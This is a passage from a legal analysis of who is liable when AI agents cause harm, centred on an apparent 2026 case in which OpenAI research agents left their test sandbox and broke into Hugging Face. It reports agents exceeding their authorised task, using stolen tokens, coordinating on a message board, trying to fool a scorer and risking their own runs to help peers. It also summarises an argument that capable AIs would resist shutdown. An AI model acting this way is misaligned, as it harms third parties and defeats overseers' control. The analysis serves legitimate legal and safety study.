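NPR reports that the state is also asking for damages, but the title of its complaint lists abatement, an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief. LASST is asking for court orders. So OpenAI could lose both cases without having to pay Hugging Face's clean-up costs.

Bonta was still promoting his suit in a newsletter on 22 November, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. OpenAI's objection that it has been singled out may not stay true for long. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated to the same month, lists four nonprofits as claimants and names Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies alongside OpenAI. The published copy has no case number, so it may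 not have been filed in that form.

Hugging Face has the clearest loss and would have the least trouble establishing standing. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, has said he has no plans to sue, though he told CBS that he feared a spread of attacks by agents whose creators aren't accountable for them. He could still change his mind, since California generally allows two or three years to bring claims like these. The company's employees, customers and shareholders might also be able to sue, according to The Indian Express, but many of them would have only financial losses.

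## The view that operators, users and contractors share the responsibility

Those who think responsibility should be shared hold that each party answers for the part of the risk it controlled. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI was both developer and operator, so responsibility hardly needed dividing between those roles. There is more to divide when a company builds a service on another company's model, as Dunmore does in the invented example, or when a developer hires a contractor to run a test.

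Whoever runs an agent sets its goal, gives it credentials and decides what it may do without asking. The same model can do far more harm with a company's cloud password than with read-only access to a calendar. A developer with many thousands of customers can't inspect every set-up. Law firms already tell clients to expect to be held responsible for their agents. For example, Shumaker's *9 Insidious Ways that AI Agents Increase Your Risk* warns businesses that they are still responsible for any task they delegate to an agent.

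A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in 2024, in a case that Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes. Air Canada argued that its website chatbot was in effect a separate entity, responsible for its own wrong answer, but the tribunal held the airline to what the chatbot had said. The dispute was between a company and its customer, so it is only a rough guide to what a company owes outsiders.

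Developers can also see some of what their customers do. When a model runs on the developer's servers, it sends every tool request from there, and the customer's harness then carries it out. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), a safeguards team monitors use and can limit or suspend a customer's access. But a monitor at Anthropic may see an agent use a login without knowing whose it is, whereas the customer knows which logins it gave the agent.

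### Bought agents and personal agents

Dunmore could easily have prevented the harm to Tern Weather by limiting the agent to a list of approved weather sites, or by setting the harness to refuse any login that Dunmore hadn't supplied. Neither precaution requires understanding how the model works. Larkfield, the developer, could have trained the model to stop and report when the free source was down. If Larkfield had learned from its own tests that the model tends to use passwords it finds, and hadn't told its customers, much of the blame would shift back to Larkfield.

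Sometimes the business doesn't know it is running an agent. Dickinson Wright points out that an employee may have started one without telling the IT or legal department. Under OpenAI's *Service Terms*, administrators of a ChatGPT Enterprise account may be able to see logs of their colleagues' use, which gives a business some chance of noticing such an agent.

A private person has much less control. Suppose a woman asks an agent to get her a refund for a concert ticket, and it finds a staff password online, logs in to the ticket office's system and issues the refund itself. She could have prevented this only by watching the agent work, and she bought it so that she wouldn't have to. The company that supplied the model and the harness was in a far better position to stop it. She should bear more of the responsibility if the agent asked whether it could use a staff password and she agreed, but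 not if it only asked whether to "continue".

Consumer terms put more of the responsibility on the user. *Provision record*, a page from ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in terms, says that since 30 September users of OpenAI's "Dots" agents have had to give them clear instructions, set suitable limits and monitor them, and are liable for the agents' transactions. Anthropic similarly makes consumers responsible for actions that its service takes on their behalf. Holding the user responsible is reasonable for a purchase the user requested, because the seller needs to know that someone will pay. It is much harder to justify for a break-in that the user never asked for and couldn't have expected.

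### Irregular's tests for Meta and Google

When a contractor runs the test, there is no separate user, and the contractor is the operator. The Indian Express reports that Meta blames its model's break-in on a misconfiguration by Irregular, which didn't immediately respond to a request for comment. If Meta is right, Irregular could have prevented the harm most easily, by trying to open an outside website from inside the sandbox before starting the agent. Irregular has said that Anthropic's tests had the same problem, which suggests a weakness in Irregular's procedures rather than one person's slip.

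Meta still chose the contractor and supplied the model, and it could have asked to see the result of such a check. Anthropic's reruns of Mythos 5 also suggest that an open connection doesn't make a model attack anyone. Meta hasn't published a comparable test, but a developer should keep some responsibility for how its model behaves, even if the contractor made the only mistake in the set-up.

Google's case is harder to judge because no one has publicly explained how Gemini got online. If Irregular left the connection open by mistake, responsibility would be divided much as it is in Meta's case. If Google had approved internet access, Google would bear most of the responsibility. Google might also argue that the companies Gemini got into had been careless, since it used a guessed password or exposed logins.

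In US law, a company that hires an independent contractor usually isn't liable for the contractor's carelessness. One exception covers work that is likely to be dangerous unless someone takes special precautions. Testing a hacking agent with its safeguards off sounds like that kind of work. Courts developed this exception for physical injuries, though, and might not extend it to stolen data. If they did, Meta would be liable for Irregular's mistake as well as any of its own.

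Before handing over a model, a developer could go beyond the offline default and set-up checks that Anthropic now asks for, and request:

- the result of a connection test from inside the sandbox, instead of the contractor's word that it is closed;
- web addresses for fictional targets that no real company can own, such as those ending in ".test", which the internet's naming rules set aside for this purpose;
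- a live copy of the agent's logs, and a person at each company who can stop the run;
- evidence that the contractor could pay for a serious breach.

The second request might have helped in the Anthropic run where Claude's fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, though an agent could still look for a company with a similar name.

### What the contracts do

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make a business customer responsible for all activity under its account and for deciding where a person should review the model's output. The June 2025 version of OpenAI's *Services Agreement* has a similar clause that includes the activity of the customer's own users.

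Anthropic promises to defend its business customers against only one kind of outside claim, that their use of its services or the output infringes someone's intellectual property. Otherwise, its liability to a customer can't exceed what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, even if Anthropic was negligent. Suppose Larkfield uses the same terms, Dunmore paid it $60,000 last year, and Tern wins $2 million from Dunmore. Dunmore could recover at most $60,000 from Larkfield under the contract, and perhaps nothing, because the terms also exclude indirect losses.

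The customer makes a broader promise in return, and the cap doesn't apply to it. The customer must defend Anthropic against outside claims related to a breach of the usage policy or to the customer's "Inputs", meaning anything that the customer or its users submit to the model. Read literally, the promise could cover almost anything an agent does, because the harness submits every tool result to the model. A court might well read it more narrowly. The terms exclude claims that arise from Anthropic's own violations of law, and California's courts are reluctant to find that a general clause like this covers a company's own active carelessness.

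Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) warns that a company with a chatbot built on Claude could also breach the policy through its users' behaviour.

The clause that has attracted the most attention makes business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Dickinson Wright attributes it to one of the biggest AI developers, which it does not name, but the wording matches terms that Meta proposed this autumn. Under those terms, quoted in The National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* (2026), customers would be "solely responsible for and assume any and all risks" associated with Meta's AI features.

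That clause is not in force. The terms were due to start on 30 October, then on 20 November, but Meta has put them on hold and expects to consult further in early 2027. Meta's *Our Approach to Updating Our Commercial Terms of Service* (2026) explains that news publishers and others had raised concerns about its web crawlers. So the delay doesn't show that Meta has changed its mind about who should bear the cost of AI mistakes.

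Meta's current terms for AI-generated adverts already make advertisers "solely responsible" for judging whether the material they use is correct and suitable, according to Search Engine Journal's *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* (2026). An advertiser can at least look at an advert before publishing it. The proposed clause would also cover changes made by features that Meta switches on automatically. Advertisers can opt out of individual features, but an advertiser who never noticed a change had very little control over it.

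Meta's separate Business AI Terms aren't among the four paused documents listed in its notice, so they may already apply. According to The National Law Review, they require customers to cover Meta's losses and legal costs from claims over their use of its Business Agents. OpenAI also revised the terms of its ChatGPT Business Hub on 18 November. A company spokesperson quoted in Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns* says businesses now release OpenAI from claims arising from their own Business Agent.

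None of these contracts binds Tern, which never agreed to them. Tern can sue Larkfield for its whole loss, whatever Dunmore signed, and the contract then determines whether Larkfield can get the money back from Dunmore. Some rules override a contract even between the people who agreed to it. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) cites a law on electronic transactions, in force in 49 US states, that lets customers reverse certain mistaken transactions despite any disclaimer.

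### Dividing a $10 million loss

In a hypothetical case, an agent breaks into a company during a contractor's test and causes a loss of $10 million. A court assigns 60% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the contractor, which left the connection open, and 10% to the victim, which had left a password in a public file. The victim's share of the fault reduces its claim to $9 million. If the contractor is insolvent, the amount the victim recovers depends on the rule for dividing the loss.

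| Invented case | Developer pays | Contractor pays | Victim recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both can pay | $6 million | $3 million | $9 million |
| Contractor insolvent, each pays only its own share | $6 million | Nothing | $6 million |
| Contractor insolvent, developer must pay the whole | $9 million | Nothing | $9 million |
| Contractor insolvent, the others split its share by fault | $8.6 million | Nothing | $8.6 million |

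American states use different rules. In California, a victim can collect an entire financial loss, minus its own share, from any one defendant at fault. Texas normally allows this only against a defendant with more than half of the fault. This developer, at 60%, would owe the full $9 million in either state, but at 45% it would owe the full amount only in California.

A developer that pays more than its share can try to recover the difference from the contractor. An expert quoted in The Indian Express compares this to a homeowner who sues a shop over a faulty product, and the shop then sues the manufacturer. Here the contractor has no money, so either the developer or the victim has to absorb the missing $3 million.

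If a contractor is insolvent and can't pay its share of the damages, it seems fairer for the developer to cover that share than for the victim to bear the loss. The developer picked the contractor and could have asked about its finances, while the victim had no say. This reasoning is weaker when the insolvent party is one of the developer's many customers, because the developer may know almost nothing about that customer.

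### Flawed components and exposed passwords

If a flaw in Artifactory let OpenAI's agents out of their sandbox, its maker, JFrog, would probably bear little of the responsibility, if any, because OpenAI was relying on a program for storing packages to contain agents trained to break into software. JFrog would deserve more blame if it had known about the flaw and left its customers exposed.

Blaming the maintainers of Brotli, the compression tool, would be harsher still, because they had fixed the cause of its flaw before anyone knew it was a security problem. The EU's new product rules make the manufacturer of a defective component liable, but they exempt free, open-source software that people publish outside any business. A company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the defect.

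A court could reasonably put a small share of the fault on a victim company that publishes its own password. But many of the exposed Hugging Face tokens belonged to users, and Tern's customer, not Tern, left the login in a public file. A company can cancel exposed logins when it finds them, but it can't stop every customer from exposing them.

A victim's carelessness should also count only up to a point. People leave passwords in public all the time, and a persistent agent that searches enough pages will find one. If each victim lost 10% of its award for this, outsiders together would bear a large part of a risk they never chose to take.

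### What a small operator can do

The National Law Review objects that businesses deploying a model have the least insight into how it behaves. A five-person company can't inspect the model or rerun the developer's safety tests, and may be unable to insure against what the agent does. It also can't negotiate terms. Meta told businesses that disagreed with its new terms to stop using its products commercially.

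Supporters of shared responsibility can reply that negligence law requires only reasonable care. A small company can keep its payment system's password from a model without understanding how the model works, and a court wouldn't expect the company to take the precautions a large laboratory would. Under AB 316, the company could still argue that nobody in its position would have foreseen the break-in.

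This is a good answer for permissions and passwords, which the operator chooses. It works less well when an agent with modest permissions does something that only its developer had reason to expect. And if an agent comes with full internet access and the setting to restrict it is hard to find, the vendor has in practice made the choice for most small customers.

### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained model so that anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. One example is GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face's staff used to analyse the July attack. The developer can't see what people do with their copies, suspend an account or withdraw a version that turns out to be dangerous. According to McCabe, AI companies warn that such models make responsibility harder to assign.

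When the developer is missing, the operator could still share responsibility, and so could anyone who modified the model, built the harness or rents out computers that run it. A hosting company is the closest substitute for the developer, because it may be able to see requests and cut off a customer. But someone who runs the model at home needs no host, and may be impossible to find or have no money.

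The developer does control the decision to release the model. A court could ask whether it first tested how the model behaves with its safeguards removed, since people often remove them. If a criminal turned the model into a hacking tool, the developer could fairly argue that the criminal caused the harm. That argument is much weaker if someone gave the unmodified model office work and it broke into another company's systems to finish the job, as OpenAI's agents apparently tried to do at RubyGems.

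The licence for Meta's Llama models disclaims all warranties, according to Under30CEO's *AI Liability* (2026). But such a disclaimer affects only people who accepted the licence, so it doesn't settle who is responsible for harm to outsiders.

The rule for dividing losses matters even more here, because the developer may be the only party with money. Suppose a court puts 85% of the fault for a $10 million loss on an operator who has disappeared, 5% on the developer for a careless release and 10% on the victim. The developer could owe $9 million in California but would normally owe $500,000 in Texas, where the victim would bear the other $9.5 million.

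## The view that the agent itself should be answerable

If the operator has disappeared and the developer owes only a small share of the damages, the agent is the only party left to answer for the rest. No person told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, and many of them wrote that the attack was outside their task. But people who want to hold an agent answerable may mean that it is morally to blame, that it has legal duties, or that it should pay or face punishment. Each can be true without the others. For example, a company can owe damages without having a conscience, and a thief who is entirely to blame may have no money to repay anyone.

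### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) makes the classic argument that a machine can leave nobody to blame. It starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which means that they know the relevant facts and can choose to act differently. This principle is easy to apply to an ordinary product. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

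A machine that learns in use can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user expected. Matthias imagines a robot pet that learns to save battery power by galloping, and then runs into a small child. The manufacturer didn't program the gallop, and the parents only switched the robot on. These machines learn by trial and error, so some errors will happen however good the engineering is. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame people for acts they couldn't control, and unrealistic to give up the machines. He calls the result a responsibility gap. He attributes the act to the machine but doesn't propose blaming it.

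The main reply is that people chose to build and run the machine, so they can be responsible for taking the risk even if nobody could have predicted the particular accident. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning elevator without proper warnings, but he treats that as a separate matter. He also doesn't think statistics help, because knowing that 97% of elevators perform close to their best doesn't guarantee that a particular one will. That argument is much less convincing for a developer that launches tens of thousands of agents, because it can expect some of them to misbehave, measure how many do, and decide whether to continue.

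The gap in the July case is therefore small. OpenAI could not have predicted which agent would find the Hugging Face tokens, but it had clear warnings before it restarted its tests. Someone who asks an agent to get a refund on a concert ticket has far less warning.

A developer may also have taken every known precaution, in which case perhaps nobody is to blame. The victim could still receive compensation. Matthias notes that if a Mars rover falls into a hole through nobody's fault, society bears the cost, which it can spread widely through taxes and insurance.

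### The agent that declined

By Matthias's test, the agents themselves could be to blame only if they knew the facts and could have chosen differently. There is decent evidence that they knew, since many of them wrote that they did. But METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack grew soon joined the attack. The agents on the board usually had impossible tasks and were already looking for ways to cheat, so this rate doesn't apply to agents in general.

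At least one agent declined to join the attack. It noticed a Hugging Face account that had uploaded malicious datasets and guessed that another agent controlled it. METR paraphrases its conclusion as "This is malicious activity, I should avoid it." Most of the agents in the attack ran on the same research model. If the agent that declined did too, agents running on that model could decide either way, which suggests that joining was not inevitable. But a model's output is partly random, and each agent had read different messages by then, so a single line on the board might have changed this agent's decision. METR doesn't explain why it stayed out.

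All this shows practical understanding, in that the agents could tell which systems belonged to their task and apply that distinction to their own plans. It leaves open whether their written reasoning caused their actions, and whether the distinction mattered to them in a way that would make blame appropriate.

METR also couldn't examine how training had shaped the agents, whose training in persistence and collaboration may have left them with little capacity to resist hundreds of peers. They didn't choose that training, but people don't choose their upbringing either and are still blamed for what they do. One difference is that the company that trained the agents would benefit if the blame passed from it to the agents.

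Blaming someone usually involves asking them to explain themselves. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are no longer running, and OpenAI has locked away the model that most of them used. A new copy of that model could write a convincing apology, but it would have no memory of the attack.

### Legal duties without personhood

A court can ask whether conduct broke a rule without settling any of this. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that the law treat an AI agent as a "legal actor". The law would treat the agent's actions as the agent's own and impose duties on it, but wouldn't have to give it rights. A legal person, such as an adult or a company, has both. Small children already have many rights and few duties. It is rarer to have many duties and few rights, and O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the main historical example, slavery, should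 not be a model.

O'Keefe and colleagues compare an agent to a knife. After a stabbing, people blame the attacker and not the knife, but if a knife could perceive a murder coming and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to. Current models can read and reason about statutes in ordinary language, so nobody has to translate the law into code. Where a rule depends on intention, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest looking for something that works like an intention, such as a plan or disposition to bring about a particular result.

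The duty would also require developers to design agents that refuse to follow illegal orders or use illegal methods, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. Otherwise, a company could replace an employee, who may not legally break into computers, with an agent that has no legal duties.

A law-following agent would have stopped in July when it recognised that nobody had authorised it to touch Hugging Face's systems. The agents recognised this but carried on. OpenAI's published rules for its models, which O'Keefe and colleagues quote in their February 2025 version, already forbade "directly taking illegal actions". It isn't clear whether OpenAI trained the research model on those rules. But training an agent to put that duty ahead of passing its test is plainly harder than writing the duty down. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that agents won't follow the law by default. Even an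 agent that tries to follow the law could break it by mistake, as Claude Opus 4.7 may have done when it took a real company for a fictional target.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) compares legal actors with entities in Spain that have no legal personality. One example is the owners of a block of flats, who can owe taxes and be sued as a group. The comparison shows that the legal form is workable, but the group's duties ultimately fall on owners who can pay, and an agent has no equivalent.

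### What a sanction would be

A court that found an agent had broken its duty would first have to decide what to punish. A single run ends within hours or days, and the model learns nothing from it unless the developer uses it in training. The model lasts longer, but punishing it would also punish every other copy, possibly including the one that declined.

The threat of ending its run might not deter an agent much. In July some agents knowingly risked crashing their own runs to get information for the others, and in one message a volunteer was asked to accept "permadeath". Retraining can change how later copies behave, and people hope prison will change behavior too, but retraining is more like recalling a car with faulty brakes. If the developer has to withdraw the model, the developer is the one that loses money.

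The July agents expected a penalty for cheating, and they responded mainly by trying to fool the scorer. A threat of punishment may have the same effect on other agents if they think they can avoid detection.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give a more theoretical reason to doubt sanctions. They consider future AI systems that are at least as capable as people and whose goals differ from their owners'. Today's rules would let an owner shut down or retrain such a system at will, so the system would have reason to resist. They model this as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone, and a shutdown counts as an attack. The game's payoffs are illustrative, and only their order matters.

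| | Humans leave the AI alone | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI leaves humans alone | 3,000 each | AI 0, humans 5,000 |
| AI attacks | AI 5,000, humans 0 | 1,000 each |

Whatever the humans do, the AI does better by attacking. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if they don't attack, and 1,000 instead of 0 if they do. The same is true for the humans, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Threatening the AI with fines or deletion changes nothing, because it already expects to lose everything if the humans get their way. A promise never to shut it down wouldn't help much either, because the humans would still gain by breaking it.

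Salib and Goldstein would therefore give such systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can. An AI might trade a cure for a disease in return for computing time. Over many such deals, both sides gain more from peace than from a single victory. Peace still isn't guaranteed, because each side would attack if it expected the other to. The law would therefore serve partly to signal that humans mean to cooperate.

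An AI with property could grow rich and use its wealth against people. Salib and Goldstein reply that such an AI would have to be extremely powerful before it gained more from fighting than from trading, and that the law could withdraw the rights from any AI that used its wealth to become more dangerous. But someone would have to notice the danger in time, and developers have already struggled to do that with agents that own no property.

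The July attack is weak evidence for this theory. The agents were trying to pass a test, and METR reports no sign that they were resisting shutdown or that money would have tempted them. The article's most relevant claim for present agents is that basic rights have to come before enforceable duties. O'Keefe and colleagues think an agent can have duties without rights, because they rely on its design and on the people behind it. Salib and Goldstein want the agent to have something of its own to lose, which a court could also take to pay a victim.

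### Electronic persons

The European Parliament raised a similar possibility in February 2017, when its resolution on robotics asked the European Commission to consider eventually giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause. More than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics objected in an open letter the following year. They thought the idea overestimated what robots could do, and that companies were a poor model for it because people represent and direct them.

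In 2019 an expert group advising the Commission also concluded that electronic persons were unnecessary, because existing people and companies could answer for the harm. It added that an electronic person would need its own funds to pay claims, which would in practice cap what victims could recover. Parliament abandoned the idea in 2020.

Companies raise the same problem in a milder form. A company owns assets that a court can seize, and it acts through directors and employees whom a court can question and sometimes punish. But its shareholders normally lose only what they invested. In a 1966 New York case, a taxi owner had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with one or two cabs and the minimum $10,000 of insurance. A pedestrian injured by one of the cabs sued the owner personally, and the state's highest court held that splitting the fleet did not by itself make him liable.

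The strongest objection to electronic persons is that a developer could give each of 700 agents its own legal identity and an almost empty bank account. If the agent is liable instead of the developer, the developer is protected and the victim gets almost nothing. California's AB 316 stops developers from blaming the AI's autonomy, but electronic personality could bring that excuse back in another form.

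In an invented case, an agent with $100,000 in its account causes a loss of $10 million.

| Rule | Who pays | Victim recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent is liable | Agent | $100,000 |
| Only the agent is liable, and it must have $5 million of insurance | Agent and insurer | $5.1 million |
| The same, with a public fund for the rest | Agent, insurer and fund | $10 million |
| The agent and the developer are both liable, without insurance | Agent and developer | $10 million |

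### Insurance and compensation funds

The 2017 resolution anticipated part of this objection by suggesting compulsory insurance for robots and a fund for damage that no policy covered. It also suggested that manufacturers, owners and others who paid into the fund might have their liability limited, which would partly restore the shield.

Parliament's 2020 proposal kept the insurance requirement but made people liable instead of the robot. Operators of high-risk AI systems would have been liable without proof of fault, up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property and some other losses. The proposal never became law. Compulsory insurance works only if the minimum coverage is high enough, as the New York pedestrian found. In the invented case, €1 million would cover little of the loss. Insurers may also find agents hard to cover, because copies of one model have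 the same weaknesses and can all cause claims in the same week.

Compulsory insurance doesn't require the agent to be a legal person. A car isn't one, and its owner buys the policy. If a developer or operator has to insure its agents anyway, electronic personality adds very little for the victim.

A fund could do more where nobody can find the person responsible. In the UK, drivers' insurers jointly finance a body that compensates people hit by uninsured or untraced drivers. A similar fund could have helped RubyGems during the four months when nobody knew whose agents had flooded it. It could also help the victim of an open-weight model whose operator has vanished. Developers could contribute according to how many agents they run, although the developer of an open-weight model has no way to count the agents other people run on it.

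## First dispute: whose knowledge and intent count

A compensation fund can pay a victim regardless of what OpenAI knew, but computer-crime law mostly punishes people who break in on purpose or at least knowingly. Nobody has produced evidence that a person at OpenAI meant its agents to attack Hugging Face, or knew about the attack while it was happening. The company describes what its agents did as "dangerous actions that no human directed", according to L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

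At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said hacking laws might not cover some of these cases because they require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers instead.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

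The main American hacking statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. Its broadest offence covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and so obtains information from a protected computer. In practice, almost any computer on the internet is protected. The Act is mainly a criminal law, but a victim with losses of at least $5,000 in a year can also sue.

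Hugging Face could easily prove its loss. Under the Act, loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to a break-in, assessing the damage and restoring the systems. This covers much of the staff time and specialists' fees that a negligence claim might not cover.

There is also little doubt that the access was unauthorised. Only Hugging Face could permit access to its servers, and the agents got in with stolen tokens and a malicious dataset. Authorisation is less clear in other incidents of 2026. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held in 2022 that reading web pages open to everyone probably isn't access "without authorization". So an agent that read public pages of the Securities and Exchange Commission probably broke no hacking law, even if OpenAI hadn't expected it to go there.

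Access is harder to prove, because the claimant has to show who accessed the system. The agents ran on OpenAI's machines and sent many of their requests through someone else's program on Modal. The indirect route shouldn't matter, since someone who breaks into a system through another person's computer has still accessed it. But a court would have to decide whether the agents' access also counts as OpenAI's.

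The biggest obstacle is the word "intentionally". Congress put it in the Act in 1986 in place of "knowingly", because it didn't want to convict people who had opened somebody else's files by mistake. A security tester who types the wrong address and gets into a stranger's system hasn't committed the offence. OpenAI can argue that it meant its agents to break into test machines and that they went elsewhere.

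That argument would have failed if OpenAI had discovered the attack on 11 July and let the agents carry on. OpenAI says it made the connection only on 20 July.

The Act also bars suits over the negligent design of software. A victim who can prove only that OpenAI trained its agents badly has to sue under another law.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on how the CFAA applies to AI agents. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon had told Perplexity before the launch that Perplexity's AI products weren't allowed in the Amazon store. Perplexity also chose not to send a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant, as National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* recounts.

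Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the CFAA and California's computer-access law. A district court ordered Perplexity to stay out while the case went on. The court relied on a 2016 ruling against a company called Power Ventures, which had entered Facebook with passwords that users had willingly shared. Under that ruling, as Mondaq summarises it, a website's owner can withdraw a company's permission, and the company's access is unauthorised if it keeps coming after a warning letter.

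The Ninth Circuit cancelled the order because of how Comet works. When a user asks for a product, the Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Only the browser, not Perplexity's servers, communicates with Amazon. The panel added, in a passage reproduced by the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and relies on direction from the user. It therefore concluded that it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers.

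The court also relied on the wording of the statute, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. It took "whoever" to mean a person, not an AI tool. According to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*, the judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They worried that a new reading aimed at Perplexity could expose ordinary users to prosecution.

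The ruling decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far, and the court said that the legal understanding of agents would change with the technology. The judges had found the case difficult. According to a Reuters report on Stockopedia, one judge suggested at the hearing that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters on its own, and another asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" The panel could decide the case without answering that question because a human shopper had sent the agent to Amazon.

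Someone who asks Comet to find a kettle wants the agent to visit Amazon and could visit the site themselves. In July, nobody with any right to enter Hugging Face's servers had asked OpenAI's agents to do so. OpenAI ran the agents on its own machines with no customer directing them, so holding the company responsible would not expose an innocent customer to prosecution. If an agent is the tool of whoever directs it, the agents in July could only have been OpenAI's tools.

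So the ruling could help a victim show that the access was OpenAI's, but it makes intent harder to prove. If the agents were only tools, only OpenAI's intent counts, and OpenAI had directed them at a test server. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the user (in effect, OpenAI) had authorised only that server. A victim could quote this to show that the agent knew it was trespassing, but OpenAI could also use it as evidence that the company hadn't sent the agent beyond the test server.

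The panel reached the same result under California's computer-access law, but California's courts don't have to follow a federal court's reading of a state statute. According to Bot Mutiny, LASST, the nonprofit suing OpenAI in San Francisco, relies on a part of that law that also covers anyone who knowingly "cause[s] to be accessed" a computer without permission. That wording describes a company behind an agent much better than "accesses" does. LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, and AB 316 doesn't help with that because it only removes a defence.

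### Knowledge spread across a company

Courts usually treat what employees learn in their jobs as the company's knowledge. They disagree about whether to combine what several employees know when each knows a harmless-looking part. In 1987 a federal appeals court let a jury add up what different employees of the Bank of New England knew about a customer's large cash withdrawals, which the bank had failed to report. In a 2010 fraud case, another appeals court refused to find guilty knowledge by combining facts that employees knew separately and innocently.

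Knowledge at OpenAI was split in this way among the internal team in May, the on-call staff in June and the responders in July. The leaders above them apparently didn't have all of it when the cyber evaluations restarted.

Together, those pieces make a strong case that OpenAI was careless. But they don't include knowledge that agents were going to attack Hugging Face, so even the Bank of New England rule might not be enough to prove a knowing break-in.

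LASST's fallback is wilful blindness, which the Supreme Court said in 2011 requires a person to believe a fact is very probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it. A manager who told staff not to check whether agents were online, because the answer might delay the research, would fit that description, but responders who investigated an alert and misjudged it would not. LASST alleges that the company knew hundreds of agents were running amok without proper safeguards (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*), but it will need documents to show who knew.

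The California Attorney General's complaint leaves open whether OpenAI knew what its agents were doing. The state alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that the agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources, and OpenAI would have known about the signs only if it ignored them. The state doesn't have to choose between the two, because its claims of unfair practices and public nuisance don't require it to prove that OpenAI meant to break in anywhere. It also alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" developed models without adequate safeguards, but OpenAI could have known that safeguards were missing without knowing about a break-in.

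### Treating the agent's aims as the company's

One solution is to look for intention in the agent and then assign it to whoever runs the agent. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, by LawAI, a legal research institute, discusses one way to take the first step. Under what it calls the Fictive Approach, an agent breaks the law if it does something that would have been illegal for a human to do. The second step would work like the rule that makes employers pay for their employees' wrongs.

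On the July facts, this approach would give Hugging Face an easy case. Many agents wrote that the servers were outside their task and entered them anyway, and the same words in a human hacker's diary would be damning. The approach would also stop a company from escaping hacking law just because its staff hadn't read what its agents were planning.

The rule gives strange results when the agent wrongly believes it is in an exercise, as Claude Opus 4.7 apparently did when it broke into a real company. A human with that belief might not have intended any unauthorised access, so the victim could lose its case despite suffering the same harm as if the agent had known the company was real. The outcome would also depend on how much the agent happened to write down, and newer models reveal less.

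The idea is also hard to accept in a criminal case, where it could mean sending an engineer to prison for a purpose that only the agent had. It seems more suitable for making a company pay compensation than for criminal punishment.

### Asking what a careful company would have done

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, two law professors at Yale, argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that current AI programs don't have intentions as people do, so a law that depends on intention could let those who use AI escape liability. They would hold the people and companies behind the program to objective standards, such as whether they took reasonable care to reduce the risk, instead of looking for an intention in the program.

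On this view, it doesn't matter which OpenAI team knew what, as long as a reasonable company would have combined what its teams knew. A court doesn't have to interpret the agents' shorthand either. The victim of a mistaken agent is in the same position as the victim of a knowing one, which seems right.

This approach gives up on hacking law. The CFAA requires intent and bars claims over negligent design, so a judge can't simply read "reasonable care" into it. Unless legislators changed the statute, victims would have to rely on negligence law, which limits recovery for financial losses. Criminal law also usually requires more than carelessness, because a small company that sets up its agent badly may deserve to pay for the damage but not to be treated as a hacker.

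### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to change the statute. Their AI Agent Accountability Act, announced on 1 October 2026, would extend parts of the CFAA to people who run agents and companies that develop them, and would let federal and state attorneys general sue to stop violations. The table applies the two tests, as summarised by MeriTalk, a government technology news site, to the break-in at Hugging Face.

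| | Operators | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| What they must know | That they are running the agent | That the agent can hack, or they must have had reason to know it |
| What must go wrong | The agent "recklessly causes" damage or loss through hacking | They fail to put reasonable safeguards in place |
| OpenAI in July | Certainly ran the agents; recklessness is open to argument | Certainly knew what they could do; the safeguards are open to argument |

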